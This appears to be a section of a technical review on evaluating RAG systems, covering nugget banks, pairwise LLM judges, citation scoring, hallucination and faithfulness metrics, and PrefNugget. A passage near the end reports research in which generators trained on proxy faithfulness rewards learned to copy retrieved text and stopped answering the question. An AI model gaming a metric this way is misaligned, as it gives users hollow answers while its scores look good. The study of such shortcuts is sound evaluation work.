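A nugget bank can show that a fact is missing, but not why. In their study of Search Arena, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues name two possible causes: the retriever may have missed the relevant document, or the language model may have had the document in its prompt and not used it. They suggest that a retrieval failure could mean the embeddings (the vectors used for search) need improving, and that the lost comparison might serve as a training example. They proposed this as a next step and did not test it.

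To distinguish the causes, an evaluator also needs links from each nugget to the passages in the collection that state it, and a log of what each system retrieved, what reached the language model and what the model wrote at each stage.

| What the links and logs show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| No passage in the collection states the fact | A gap in the collection |
| A passage states it, but the retriever did not return that passage | Retrieval |
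| The retriever returned the passage, but it never reached the prompt | Filtering, or a limit on length |
| The passage was in the prompt, but no draft mentions the fact | Generation |
| A draft mentions the fact, but the final answer does not | A later editing step |

System A, for example, left out the 8 a.m. restriction. If the timetable notice is missing from A's retrieval log, the team should work on the retriever. If the notice was in the prompt, a better retriever won't help. The team can test the diagnosis by adding the notice to the prompt, or moving it to the top if it was already there, and generating the answer again several times.

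Zendel and colleagues traced one failure through the system's log. Their system owa-glm5, which runs on the open-weight model GLM-5, scored zero on a question about the rules for using AI in hiring and lost all eight of its comparisons on that question. The log recorded 12 searches and a 922-word draft, so the system had found evidence and used it. A review step then prompted the model to add a citation to the opening sentence and keep the rest. The model returned only the corrected sentence, 21 words long, and the software accepted it as the whole answer. No one could have identified this cause from the score and the losses alone, and a team that considered only retrieval and generation would have looked in the wrong place.

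Reliable links between nuggets and passages are expensive, so researchers often have a language model create them. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) uses such links for 56 questions from TREC 2024. Judged against human assessment, about 31% of the links point to passages that don't state the fact (about 69% precision), and the links miss about 10% of the passages that do (about 90% recall).

False links make the generator look worse than it is. Suppose the retriever returns one linked passage for each of 100 nuggets, and the generator passes on 80% of the facts it receives and adds none of its own. If the links are 69% precise, 69 passages state the fact, and the generator omits about 14 of those facts. Another 31 facts are missing from the answers because the linked passages never contained them. An evaluator who trusts the links would blame the generator for 45 omissions when it caused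 only about 14. Checking the links behind missing nuggets by hand would remove most of this error and take much less work than checking every link.

A quicker approach is to compare coverage in the retrieved passages with coverage in the answers. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) reports a score of 0.910 on human nuggets for the retrieved evidence, but a vital coverage of only 0.461 for the written answers. This suggests, though only weakly, that most of the loss came after retrieval. The two figures come from separate submissions, and the retrieval score also gives half credit for okay nuggets.

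Retrieval often limits the answer. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) cites earlier work in which coverage in the retrieved documents correlated strongly with coverage in the final answers. This correlation helps a team decide where to look first, but it can't identify the cause of a particular omission. Many common RAG metrics can't either. *Re:CAP* (2026), which is about auditing the retrievers of working systems, points out that these metrics assess retrieval only indirectly, through the quality of the answer, and that direct audits usually need nuggets or sub-questions prepared in advance.

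### More complete but less precise

Infineon's product assistant shows how a single ranking can hide a trade-off. When RAG-Fusion and plain RAG used the same retrieval method, RAG-Fusion won 259 of the 600 comparisons, lost 110 and tied 231. It won 70% of the comparisons that were not ties, and it ranked above plain RAG by Elo with each of the three retrieval methods.

Rackauckas and colleagues also had an Infineon expert grade answers from both kinds of system from 0 to 2 on relevance, accuracy, completeness and precision. Completeness meant giving all the information needed, and precision meant answering about the specific product in the question. RAG-Fusion scored significantly higher on completeness (*p* ≈ 0.01) and lower on precision (*p* ≈ 0.04). A Bonferroni correction for the four criteria would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, so the evidence on precision is weaker.

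Rackauckas and colleagues explain that RAG-Fusion's longer answers tend to be more complete but also have more room to discuss other products. An engineer who needs the supply voltage of one sensor may be worse off with an answer that also covers other sensors, though the same answer may help a salesperson exploring the product range. The Elo ranking combines completeness and focus in whatever proportion the judge used, so a team can't tell from it which system suits which user. The researchers therefore declined to conclude that RAG-Fusion gives better answers in general.

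### Asking the judge to explain

RAGElo's judge explains each verdict, and its explanation may well mention a missing fact. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, who used a similar prompt with GPT-4.1, considered the free-form explanations of limited use for diagnosis because they lack a structure that would point to specific improvements. They didn't measure how often the explanations were right.

Ebadian and colleagues' test with flawed experiment plans suggests that a judge can notice real faults and still give an unreliable account of how much they matter. Explanations are also hard to aggregate. Infineon's round robin produced 3,000 of them, and someone would have to sort them into common categories to show which facts a system tends to miss. Sorting them by fact would amount to building a nugget bank after the judging.

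A judge can also grade each criterion separately. In Pradhan and colleagues' legal comparison, separate grades showed that the newer system was more complete and the older one more readable. But a low completeness grade doesn't show which fact is missing, and the grades may be inaccurate.

Rackauckas and colleagues compared an LLM's grades on their four criteria with an expert's. Kendall's tau was about 0.56, and the LLM's grades were 0.12 points higher on average. The limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences, ran from −1.17 to 1.41. On a scale from 0 to 2, a difference of one point can separate a partly complete answer from a fully complete one. The calculation pooled all four criteria and both kinds of system, so it doesn't show whether the LLM could distinguish completeness from precision. The trade-off in the previous section comes from the expert's grades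 alone. To show that grading each criterion separately gives a reliable diagnosis, a study would need to report agreement for each criterion and check whether the LLM finds the same trade-offs as the expert.

### The limits of nugget banks

If a nugget bank is incomplete, a system gets no credit for finding a useful fact outside it. Dietz advises experts to check whether low-ranked systems omit useful information or found information the bank doesn't list. A nugget worded too specifically matches no answer, and one worded too generally matches every strong answer. For example, "the ferry has rules for bicycles" would be too general to separate any of the three systems above. Dietz's annotation tool helps experts word nuggets by showing them, as they write, which passages in the systems' answers would match.

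*Insider Knowledge* (2026) also warns that a competent RAG system can reproduce or approximate the nuggets in an LLM-made bank, even if people filtered them afterwards. The system would then score well partly because it favors the same content as the evaluator, whether or not users consider that content important.

Some systems already work much like the evaluation. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents Crucible, which writes its own nugget bank for each question and uses it to guide the answer. Crucible clearly beat an earlier nugget-based system on nugget recall and citation support. The test used a TREC collection whose nuggets people had written without an LLM, so the result doesn't simply reflect agreement between two models. That would be harder to rule out if the evaluation's nugget bank had been generated automatically.

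Dietz therefore wants people to decide which facts matter before they see any suggestion from a model, and to leave only the matching to the LLM. Pradeep and colleagues found lower agreement with nuggets written from scratch, which suggests that drafts influence the people who edit them. This isn't proof, because the two groups of questions were different.

Strong systems also get very similar scores. In the fully automatic results for TREC 2025, the top eleven submissions scored between 0.41 and 0.43. In 2026, Zendel and colleagues found no significant difference among their four leading systems on any of six coverage measures. Like pairwise rankings, nugget scores separated strong systems from weak ones, but with 17 or 25 questions they could not order the leaders.

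A fixed list of nuggets is a poor fit for ambiguous questions, such as the query "Potatoes" in Search Arena. A good answer loses marks if the list covers a different interpretation, or if the list covers every interpretation and the answer sensibly addresses only one. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that nugget scores agreed most closely with users on questions that require a lot of knowledge, where it is usually clearer what a full answer should contain.

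Their nuggets came partly from the two answers being compared, so a system's score could change with its opponent. The bicycle example shows how large this effect can be if the answers are the only source of nuggets and each fully stated fact becomes one.

| Answers used to make the bank | Nuggets in the bank | System A's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 5/9 = 56% |
| A and C | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
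| None (the staff's list) | 10 | 5/10 = 50% |

A's answer is the same in every row, but it looks much better beside C because C contributes only one fact that A lacks. This kind of bank can explain why one answer beat another, but like the win rate, it depends on the opponent, and it can't reveal facts that both answers miss. Adding web pages to the sources, as Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues did, reduces both problems, but the bank still changes with the opponent.

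Even with a good bank, coverage is only part of what readers value. In TREC 2026, assessors compared whole answers side by side on 17 questions and favoured owa-glm5 over sol-research-first, a system running on GPT-5.6 Sol, on 13 of them (*p* = 0.006), even though owa-glm5 had slightly lower vital coverage (0.853 against 0.892). On a question about school safety, owa-glm5 covered only 25% of the vital items but won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while sol-research-first covered 75% and won six of 14.

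Readability may be part of the reason. By a standard formula, reading owa-glm5's answers takes about 16 years of schooling, and reading the other system's takes about 22. But Zendel and colleagues found that the questions with the largest gaps in readability were not the ones with the strongest preferences. On another 25 questions, assessors wrote nuggets before comparing the answers, and the preference went the other way, though not significantly (*p* = 0.11). Writing the nuggets first may have changed what the assessors looked for, but the questions were also different.

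A coverage score also has no built-in penalty for length. In the same evaluation, longer answers tended to have higher coverage, with an average within-question correlation of 0.42 on the first set and 0.72 on the automatic nuggets. This isn't necessarily a bias, but a system can add useless text or false statements without lowering its score. If system A also claimed that the ticket office lends bags, its coverage would stay at 50%, unless the bank included what Dietz calls an "avoid" nugget for that mistake.

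## What a verdict does not say about hallucination

An invented claim, such as the one about the ticket office lending bags, can leave a system's win rate unchanged or even raise it, for three reasons.

A system can win a head-to-head comparison with a false answer. Suppose one system tells the traveller that folding bicycles always go free, and another says they cost 9 euros each way even in a bag. Both are wrong, but a judge that has to choose will still name a winner. Ratings have the same limit, because the Bradley–Terry model measures only differences between systems. If every system started inventing one more fact per answer, the ratings might not change. Search Arena's users can reject both answers, but RAGElo's judge can only pick a winner or declare a tie, so its ties may include pairs of good answers and pairs of false ones.

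An LLM judge that doesn't see the source documents can check an answer only against what it learned in training, which may be enough for a famous date but not for one ferry company's rules.

A single verdict also mixes accuracy with everything else the judge values, so completeness or style can outweigh an error. Soumik found that style had a much larger effect than position. The five judges' bias scores, where 0 means no preference, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 for style and were at most 0.04 for position. On style, the judges mostly favoured formatted text over plain prose.

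The more helpful system can also be the less safe one. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers found the language model Gemma 3n more helpful than Gemma 4, but they chose Gemma 4 because it gave fewer dangerous answers. In three counts on one set of questions, Gemma 4 gave 0, 1 and 0 dangerous answers, compared with 4, 11 and 15 for Gemma 3n.

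### A higher win rate with more unsupported claims

In this invented example, two systems answer 100 questions for the ferry company. The fuller system always gives a detailed answer, while the careful system states only what its passages support. The last two columns show which answer a judge might prefer.

| Questions | Fuller system | Careful system | Judge without documents | Judge with documents |
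|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with good evidence | 4 supported claims, 1 unsupported | 3 supported claims | Fuller | Fuller |
| 20 with no evidence | 3 unsupported claims | Tells the user that the passages don't answer the question | Fuller | Careful |
| 30 simple lookups | 4 supported claims | 2 supported claims, more direct | Careful | Careful |

Without seeing the documents, the judge gives the fuller system a 70% win rate, although 70 of that system's 100 answers contain at least one unsupported claim. The fuller system makes 430 claims, 110 of them unsupported, while the careful system makes 210, all supported.

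When given the documents, the judge recognises the 20 invented answers, and the fuller system's win rate falls to 50%. It falls no further because, on the first 50 questions, the judge gives more weight to one extra supported fact than to one unsupported claim. Some users would make the opposite choice, and the win rate doesn't show which choice the judge made.

### Three faults that need different data

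People use "hallucination" for at least three faults: a false claim, a claim that the retrieved documents don't support, and a citation that doesn't back its sentence. To see how they differ, suppose the ticket office does lend bags, and the fare without a bag has risen to 8 euros since the company wrote its ticket rules. Each sentence below cites those rules.

| Sentence | True? | Does a retrieved passage support it? | Does the cited passage support it? |
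|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 a.m. crossing does not take bicycles | Yes | Yes (the timetable notice) | No |
| The ticket office will lend you a bag | Yes | No | No |
| Without a bag it costs 6 euros each way | No | Yes | Yes |

Each fault requires different data.

- To find false claims, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the system, such as an expert's gold answer or human labels for whether each claim is true. FEVER, one of the datasets listed in the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), has such labels, along with the evidence for them.
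- To find unsupported claims, the evaluator needs the passages that each system retrieved, but no gold answer.
- To find bad citations, the evaluator needs each sentence and the passages it cites.

*MAM-AI* further divides unsupported claims into contradictions, which conflict with the passages (a wrong dose, for example), and unsupported additions, which are clinical claims the passages don't contain. If the passages are right, a contradiction is an error, but an addition may still be true.

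The 6-euro fare would pass a faithfulness check because the system repeated its source correctly, and the fault is in the document. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which presents a RAG system for screening breaches of environmental law, warns that a report can cite a wrongly retrieved condition and still count as faithful, so its evaluation also checks whether a report stays within the scope of the right industrial plant.

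The evaluation toolkit *AuditKIT* (2026) includes checks for documents that were out of date on the day of the decision or that the user had no right to see. These checks need a dated copy of the collection and a list of the passages sufficient to answer each question, but they don't need a language model.

An evaluator can test the language model alone by giving every model the same good passages. *MAM-AI* does this with passages graded as highly relevant, so any unfaithful answer must come from the model or its prompt. The scores are an upper limit, because in daily use missing and wrong passages cause further errors.

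### How TREC scores citations

Thakur and colleagues turned the citation labels from TREC 2024 into two scores. Full support earns 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0:

weighted precision = total support / number of citations judged

weighted recall = total support / number of sentences in the answer.

Precision penalises bad citations, while recall also penalises uncited sentences. The difference matters for the long ferry answer, whose second sentence claims that the ticket office lends bags.

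| Version of the long answer | Weighted precision | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Without the citation on the second sentence | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| Without the second sentence | 2/2 | 2/2 |

Deleting the bad citation gives the answer perfect precision, even though the unsupported claim remains. Farzi and colleagues use sentence support, which has the same weakness. It is the share of cited sentences whose citations all support them, so it ignores sentences without citations.

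One TREC submission that used GPT-4o scored 0.698 for precision but 0.445 for recall, which implies that more than a third of its sentences had no citation. The submission with the highest precision, 0.793, averaged fewer than five sentences per answer. A system can therefore score well on citations while leaving a lot out, which is why TREC measures coverage separately.

The labels themselves are uncertain. On 22 questions, assessors and GPT-4o independently labelled the same 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages.

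| Label | Human assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |

GPT-4o found at least partial support in about 60% of the pairs that the assessors had labelled "no support". The assessors may often have been wrong about these pairs, but if they were right, this is a serious failure by GPT-4o. Thakur and colleagues had another person relabel 537 of the disagreements from scratch, including some from a second set of 14 questions. On the 22 questions above, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. If the new labels are correct, and GPT-4o and the original assessors were right wherever they agreed, then GPT-4o was right on roughly 78% of the pairs and the assessors on 70%.

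Assessors sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, or apparently relied on their own knowledge of the topic. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or labeled a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme. Llama 3.1 405B's labels matched GPT-4o's much more closely than the assessors', but this is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, since language models make many of the same errors.

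For the other 14 questions, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and exact agreement rose from 56% to 72%. Seeing the labels probably influenced the assessors and caused some of that rise. A team testing a judge should therefore hide the judge's labels from its human assessors.

### Votes for citations that support nothing

Human votes are a poor test of whether a judge notices bad citations. In Search Arena's votes, Miroyan and colleagues found that the number of citations influenced users' preferences even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. They describe this as a gap between perceived and actual credibility.

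Opening every source takes time, so many users probably treat citations as a sign of careful work. A judge that always picked the answer with more citations would agree with these users more often than chance, without checking any of them. A judge can therefore agree closely with such votes even when the winning answers contain many unsupported claims.

### Judges with and without the documents

*UNH @ Rag4Reports*, by Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, compares automatic judges that read different material. They developed the judges for Rag4Reports, a 2026 challenge to rank RAG systems that write reports with citations. The table shows how well each judge's ranking of the development data agreed with two reference rankings, one for nugget coverage and one for citation support.

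| Judge | What it reads | Tau with nugget coverage | Tau with citation support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | Each cited sentence and its first available cited document | 0.245 | 0.527 |
| Attribution | The answer's claims and all retrieved documents | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Retrieval quality | The retrieved documents, but not the answer | 0.613 | 0.452 |
| Negation | The answer only | 0.646 | 0.269 |
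| Graded relevance | The answer only | 0.686 | 0.265 |
| Checklist | The answer only | 0.669 | −0.048 |
| Answer length | The number of characters | 0.208 | 0.195 |

Judges that read only the answers ranked systems well by coverage but poorly by citation support. The checklist judge put pairs of systems in the same order as the citation ranking slightly less than half the time, which is no better than guessing. Without access to the documents, it could not tell whether a citation supported the claim it was attached to.

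A good tau doesn't prove that a judge detects unsupported claims. The retrieval-quality judge never read the answers, yet its tau with citation support was 0.452, presumably because systems with better documents also tended to cite them better. An evaluator who wants to find hallucinations needs to check labels on single sentences as well as rankings.

The citation-accuracy judge ranked first among the challenge's submissions, with a tau of 0.558 on the test data. It uses a small model trained to detect whether one text follows from another, which needs much less compute than a large language model. Tran and colleagues conclude that citation faithfulness is the most essential signal. However, the official ranking gives citations a lot of weight, so a judge of citations had an advantage. A ranking based on what users find useful might have favoured another judge. Different students also built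 the judges with different models and prompts, so access to the documents isn't the only difference between them.

Farzi and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the effect of adding the documents. They started with a judge that graded only an answer's relevance, then combined its grade with a check of every citation against its document. They were trying to reproduce an official score that combines nugget coverage with citation support.

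| Model that graded relevance | Tau, relevance only | Tau with citation check | Top-weighted tau, relevance only | Top-weighted tau with citation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.539 | 0.532 | 0.278 | 0.359 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.473 | 0.579 | 0.208 | 0.376 |

The citation check clearly improved the overall ranking with Qwen but made almost no difference with Llama. It improved the ranking with both models when mistakes among the top systems counted more. The best tau was still below 0.6. Newer models may check citations more accurately.

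All of these judges assess one answer at a time. Judging is harder when the documents go in a pairwise prompt, because the judge has to check two answers and many citations in a single call. Thakur and colleagues observed, though only anecdotally, that GPT-4o labelled support better when it saw one passage at a time. Pooling passages, as RAGElo does, creates another problem. If a system happens to write a true claim from memory and only its rival retrieved the passage that confirms it, the judge will see support that the system never had.

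A team can measure how often its pairwise judge notices unsupported claims by planting some, as Ebadian and colleagues planted flaws in experiment plans. The team could take 100 human-checked answers and make two longer copies of each, one with an extra supported sentence and the other with an unsupported sentence of the same length. The judge would then compare each copy with the original, in both orders, with and without the documents.

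The supported copy is needed because some judges prefer longer answers. If a judge prefers the longer answer 70% of the time when the extra sentence is supported and 68% when it isn't, the judge is not responding to whether the sentence is supported. If giving the judge the documents lowers the second figure to 20% and leaves the first at 70%, doing so has solved much of the problem for that kind of error. The team should plant several kinds of error, including wrong numbers and claims that are true of a different product, since a judge may notice one kind and miss another.

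### When the right answer is to refuse

If the passages don't contain the answer, a system should tell the user. Many language models don't, even when the prompt instructs them to. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Xiao (2026) tested 12 models on questions with insufficient evidence, and the models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions.

Pairwise judging may encourage systems to invent answers rather than refuse. When a judge without the documents compares a detailed answer with a refusal, most of RAGElo's criteria would favour the detailed answer. Suppose a system correctly refuses to answer 20% of the questions and loses all of those comparisons to a rival that invents answers. It has to win 62.5% of the remaining questions to reach a 50% win rate. If both systems refuse, the natural verdict is a tie, which doesn't show whether they were right to refuse.

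Whether a refusal is right depends on what the system retrieved and on what the collection contains.

| Where the answer is | If the system answers | If the system refuses |
|---|---|---|
| In the retrieved passages | The evaluator still has to check the claims | An unnecessary refusal |
| In the collection, but not retrieved | An unsupported answer, though it may be true | An honest refusal after a retrieval failure |
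| Not in the collection | An unsupported answer, though it may be true | The right response |

To fill in this table, an evaluator needs questions that the collection can't answer. Xiao warns that if the evaluator creates them by removing the relevant evidence, or by pairing a question with passages about something else, mismatched words or the position of the evidence can reveal which questions are unanswerable. A system could then refuse correctly without understanding what is missing.

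Software can do some of the sorting. Xiao's method, RINSE, checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates them as sufficient together. It scored 0.837 at ranking sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence, while a frontier model scored 0.784 (chance is 0.5). It scored 0.684 on its hardest dataset, so people should still check a sample of its decisions.

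### Faithfulness scores without a reference

RAGAS, a widely used set of metrics, can score each answer without a rival or a gold answer. For its faithfulness score, a language model splits the answer into claims and checks each one against the retrieved passages:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims.

In the example of the two ferry systems, this score shows the difference in support that the win rate hid. Over all 100 questions, 320 of the fuller system's 430 claims (74%) have support, compared with all 210 of the careful system's claims. Unlike a win rate, the score doesn't depend on the other systems, so a system whose claims all lack support gets zero even if its rivals are no better.

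But RAGAS can penalise an honest refusal. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that the supplied text answers only in part, used it to score 20 responses. The researcher had found unsupported or added claims in 15 and none in the other five. RAGAS scored all 20 below 1, and no threshold separated the two groups. It counted advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. The study considers such metrics unsuitable when the right response is to point out a gap, though it doesn't consider this a flaw in RAGAS, which measures whether a response stays within its context. *MAM-AI*, by contrast, treats a refusal as unhelpful but not unfaithful, so a system that refused every question would never be marked unfaithful.

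The score also depends on the judge model. When the pilot study replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its judge, the stronger judge found many more added claims in the answers of both tested models, and the comparison between those models changed. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* reports a similar result for RAGAS. Claude Opus 4.7 rescored 220 examples that GPT-5.1 had scored, and the two agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.44 and a kappa of 0.35.

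A more serious failure appears when developers optimise a system for such scores. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained RAG generators on easily computed word-matching measures as proxies for what reference-free judges score. The generators learned to copy their retrieved passages. Copied text is almost always faithful to its source, so a reference-free judge would rate it highly even if it doesn't answer the question.

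Nagori checked the results on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with known answers. Generators trained with the pipeline's own trainer answered 21% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 51% for the untrained model. This count includes only answers that a model stated itself, so a model that copied an abstract without reaching a conclusion got no credit. If a model stated its answer before copying, the answer still counted and the copied text only added clutter. Much of the drop probably comes from responses that never answered the question, so it isn't evidence that the models made more false claims.

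Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). In a controlled experiment, adding a common remedy, a capped penalty for bad formatting, raised the copy rate to 0.99, compared with 0.27 when Nagori only cleaned the output.

RAGAS also returned no faithfulness score for 28% to 41% of answers from the models that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% for the untrained model on the same questions. An average that skips these answers can be misleading. If 35% of a system's answers have no score and the rest average 0.95, the average over all its answers could be from 0.62 to 0.97.

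*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows that the choice of reward affects which shortcut a model learns. With two of the rewards it tested, Llama models copied more than the untrained model on every set of questions. Penalising copying led them to write shorter answers instead, 56% to 89% of the original length. Models trained with a reward that gives credit for sentences they write themselves copied less, refused less often and wrote fewer empty sentences.

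A team that tunes prompts or retrieval settings to raise a faithfulness score may encounter the same shortcuts, even without training a model. It can detect them by tracking the copy rate, answer length, refusal rate and share of unscored answers alongside faithfulness, and by checking some answers against known correct ones.

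## Combining head-to-head judgments with fixed targets

Pairwise judging ranks systems without any list of facts. A nugget bank can show what an answer lacks, but it takes people hours to write. PrefNugget uses pairwise verdicts to write the nugget bank.

### How PrefNugget builds a bank

Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026), in *Too Many Questions*, developed PrefNugget to find the few nuggets that separate better answers from worse ones. Automatic nuggets that a language model writes from the user's question alone are often so general that every strong system covers them. Those drawn from many answers or documents are more specific, but they tend to be so numerous that grading becomes expensive. In PrefNugget, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, does all the judging and writing.

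1. For each user question, the model compares every system's answer with answers from four other systems. Later steps ignore ties.
2. Software ranks the answers by wins minus losses.
3. Starting with the highest-ranked answers, the model reads a winner and a loser together and writes a nugget, worded as a question, about something the winner covers much better. It sees the nuggets it has already written and reuses one where it can, so each pair adds at most one.
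4. The writing stops at 20 nuggets or after 100 pairs.
5. The model grades every answer on every nugget, from 0 (not answered) to 5 (complete and accurate). An answer's score is either its average grade or its highest single grade.

The nuggets for a request about the rising demand for avocados included how many litres of water one avocado takes to grow in Morocco and by what percentage Mexico's suitable growing area could shrink by 2050. Anyone can read such a list and dispute an item, and an evaluator can reuse it to grade a new system.

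### Agreement with official rankings

Dietz and colleagues tested the method on the three TREC 2025 tracks in the Auto-Judge benchmark: DRAGUN (28 submissions, 30 questions), RAG (51 submissions, 22 questions) and RAGTIME (59 submissions, 16 questions). They compared it with nuggets drawn from single strong answers and with nuggets written from the user's question alone. For nugget coverage on RAGTIME, Kendall's tau with the official ranking ranged from about 0.6 for the worst method to 0.8 for the best, so the worst method reversed about 20% of pairs and the best about 10%.

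No method was best on every measure. PrefNugget agreed most closely with the official DRAGUN ranking and with the RAG track's measure of how many parts of a request an answer covers, but combining the banks from all the methods worked better on the RAG track's vital nuggets.

Agreement fell when the researchers extracted nuggets from random pairs instead of starting with the strongest answers. They had no formal significance test and treated differences below 0.05 as noise, but they considered this drop significant. The preliminary ranking therefore adds useful information.

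Nuggets written without any answer or document did surprisingly well except on DRAGUN, and five were often enough. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the test questions may be too easy for modern language models, or that the organisers used such models to develop them. Either way, the result may not carry over to private collections, because a model can guess what matters about a general topic such as avocado demand but not the rules of a particular ferry company.

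PrefNugget also ranks systems hardly better than a much simpler judge does. On RAGTIME, its ranking reached a tau of 0.70 with official nugget coverage. Farzi and colleagues reached 0.69 by having Llama 3.1 70B give each answer a single relevance grade, though they averaged over all 122 questions rather than only the 16 that assessors had scored. The main reason to use PrefNugget is its readable bank.

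The score that worked best for PrefNugget was an answer's highest grade on any single nugget, which doesn't measure coverage. An answer that handles one nugget perfectly and ignores the other 19 scores the same as one that covers all 20. A good tau for this score therefore doesn't show that the bank measures completeness, and a team looking for missing facts would need to read the grades nugget by nugget.

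### What it costs

On the RAG track, the comparisons took 4,384 prompts, writing the nuggets took 747, and grading the answers took 21,474. The total of 26,605 is slightly less than the 28,050 judgments needed to compare every pair of the 51 systems on 22 questions, with each pair shown in only one order. Adding another system would take about 440 grading prompts and no new comparisons. One run took about 24 hours, and all the experiments in the study together cost $700.

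### Citations need their own check

To see whether the bank could also measure citation quality, Dietz and colleagues graded the documents each answer cited. The table gives the results on RAGTIME and the number of grading prompts each option needs on the RAG track.

| What the model graded | Tau with nugget coverage | Tau with citation support | Grading prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 0.70 | −0.01 | 21,474 |
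| The answer and its cited documents, grades multiplied | 0.70 | 0.04 | 160,316 |
| The cited documents | 0.66 | 0.20 | 855,235 |

Grading the answers gave no information about citation support. Grading the documents took 40 times as many prompts, and the grades correlated only weakly with citation support. A document can answer a nugget without supporting the sentence that cites it.

Checking each sentence against its source works better. Farzi and colleagues did this and reached a tau of 0.45 with official citation support. About 27% of pairs still came out in the opposite order, even though their judge used the same prompt as the official evaluator and a model from the same family. They attribute the differences to the version of Llama and the method of averaging, so a citation ranking can depend heavily on such details.

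The Rag4Reports challenge, whose official score combines coverage and citation support, gave a similar result. Dietz and Yang report a tau of 0.39 for PrefNugget in *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, while the citation-accuracy judge that Tran and colleagues built reached about 0.56.

### Facts that never enter the bank

A bank built from differences between answers leaves out facts that every system missed and facts that every system stated. In the earlier bicycle question, for example, systems A and B both beat C and tied with each other, so the only usable pairs are A over C and B over C. Suppose the model turned every advantage of a winner into a nugget.

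| Fact on the staff's list | In the bank? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6 euros without a bag; reservation a day ahead; boarding 20 minutes early | Yes | A states them and C doesn't |
| No bicycles at 8 a.m.; racks on the lower deck; children's bicycles free | Yes | B states them and C doesn't |
| Folding bicycles allowed | No | All three state it |
| Free in a bag; refundable until the day before | No | C states them, and neither winner has an advantage over C |
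| Ordinary bicycles cost 10 euros | No | No system states it in full |

The bank lacks three of the six vital facts. Its ranking of the systems is still sensible, with A and B each fully covering three of its six nuggets, but C scores zero even though it states three facts on the staff's list. A new system that didn't state that folding bicycles are allowed would lose no points. With dozens of systems, more facts would differ between some winner and some loser, but the bank would still lack the facts that all systems state or all systems miss.

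Dietz and Yang conclude that nuggets based on existing answers can miss relevant information, and they found some evidence of this when they used nugget banks to write reports. With a PrefNugget bank, their system covered 42.5% of the official nuggets, slightly less than the 44.7% it covered with a bank written from the model's own knowledge.

Source documents can supply facts that every system missed. AutoNuggetizer (Pradeep and colleagues) draws on a pool of relevant passages. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model summarise each retrieved document, write up to six question-and-answer pairs from the summary, merge duplicates and keep the 20 most important pairs. System rankings based on these pairs had a tau of 0.734 with rankings based on human-written nuggets and 0.505 with fully manual scores. A fact in a document that no system retrieved would still be missing.

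Li and colleagues also cite a warning from an earlier comparison of automatic and manual scores, where tau was 0.89 for 75 systems but only 0.51 for the top 20, because weak systems are easy to rank. PrefNugget's tau of 0.70 on RAGTIME covers all 59 submissions, so it may overstate how well the bank separates the top systems.

PrefNugget's tests also graded the same submissions that had supplied the nuggets, so they don't show whether a new system would be scored fairly. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) describes a suitable test for relevance labels. The organisers removed the labels that one submission had contributed, scored that submission with the remaining labels, and found that the ranking barely changed (tau close to 0.99). A harder version removes the labels contributed by all of the same team's submissions. An evaluator could similarly rebuild a PrefNugget bank without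 one team's answers and see whether that team's rank falls.

### Biases that do enter the bank

Suppose the judge prefers the long ferry answer because of its length. If the model is then asked what the winner covers better, it might write the nugget "Where can a traveller without a bag get one?" Any system that invents a lending service would get credit for answering it, and the length bias would be harder to spot in a list of questions than in a win rate.

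The experiment with random pairs shows that the preferences contain useful information, but a judge can be biased towards length and still do better than chance. The experiment didn't vary length separately from content, so it doesn't measure how much length bias ends up in the bank.

Comparing answers side by side can reveal what a list of criteria written in advance leaves out. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), which is about training language models, gives the example of a chemistry question on testing for carbon dioxide. A prepared list rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, but gives no credit for a useful remark on whether the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

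It is hard to tell a real advantage from an incidental one. In an example from *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a model is asked which of four numbers is prime, and a proposed criterion requires the justification to have two separate steps. Editing a good answer to break this rule removed its whole justification, so the edited version lost. But splitting another answer's one-step justification in two made that answer no better, so the method rejected the criterion. An evaluator could test nuggets the same way, by adding the fact to an answer that lacks it. For the bag-lending nugget, though, the judge might prefer the invented addition again, so somebody also has to check the nugget against the documents.

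*CDRRM* (2026) uses a simpler filter, keeping a set of criteria only if judging by them reproduces the original preference. But if that preference came from a bias, the filter would keep criteria that reproduce the biased preference.

Dietz and Yang advise organisers to keep human oversight, use several independent measures and never rely on a single automatically generated bank.

### Putting different questions on one scale

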